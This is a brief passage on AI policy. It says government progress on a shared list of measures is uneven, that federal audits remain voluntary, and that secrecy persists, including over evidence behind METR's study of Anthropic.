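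Governments have made uneven progress on the shared list. State laws and the White House accord address openness, and the SAFE AI Act would add government evaluators. But audits are still voluntary at the federal level, and both governments and companies keep important information secret, including much of the evidence behind METR's study of Anthropic.
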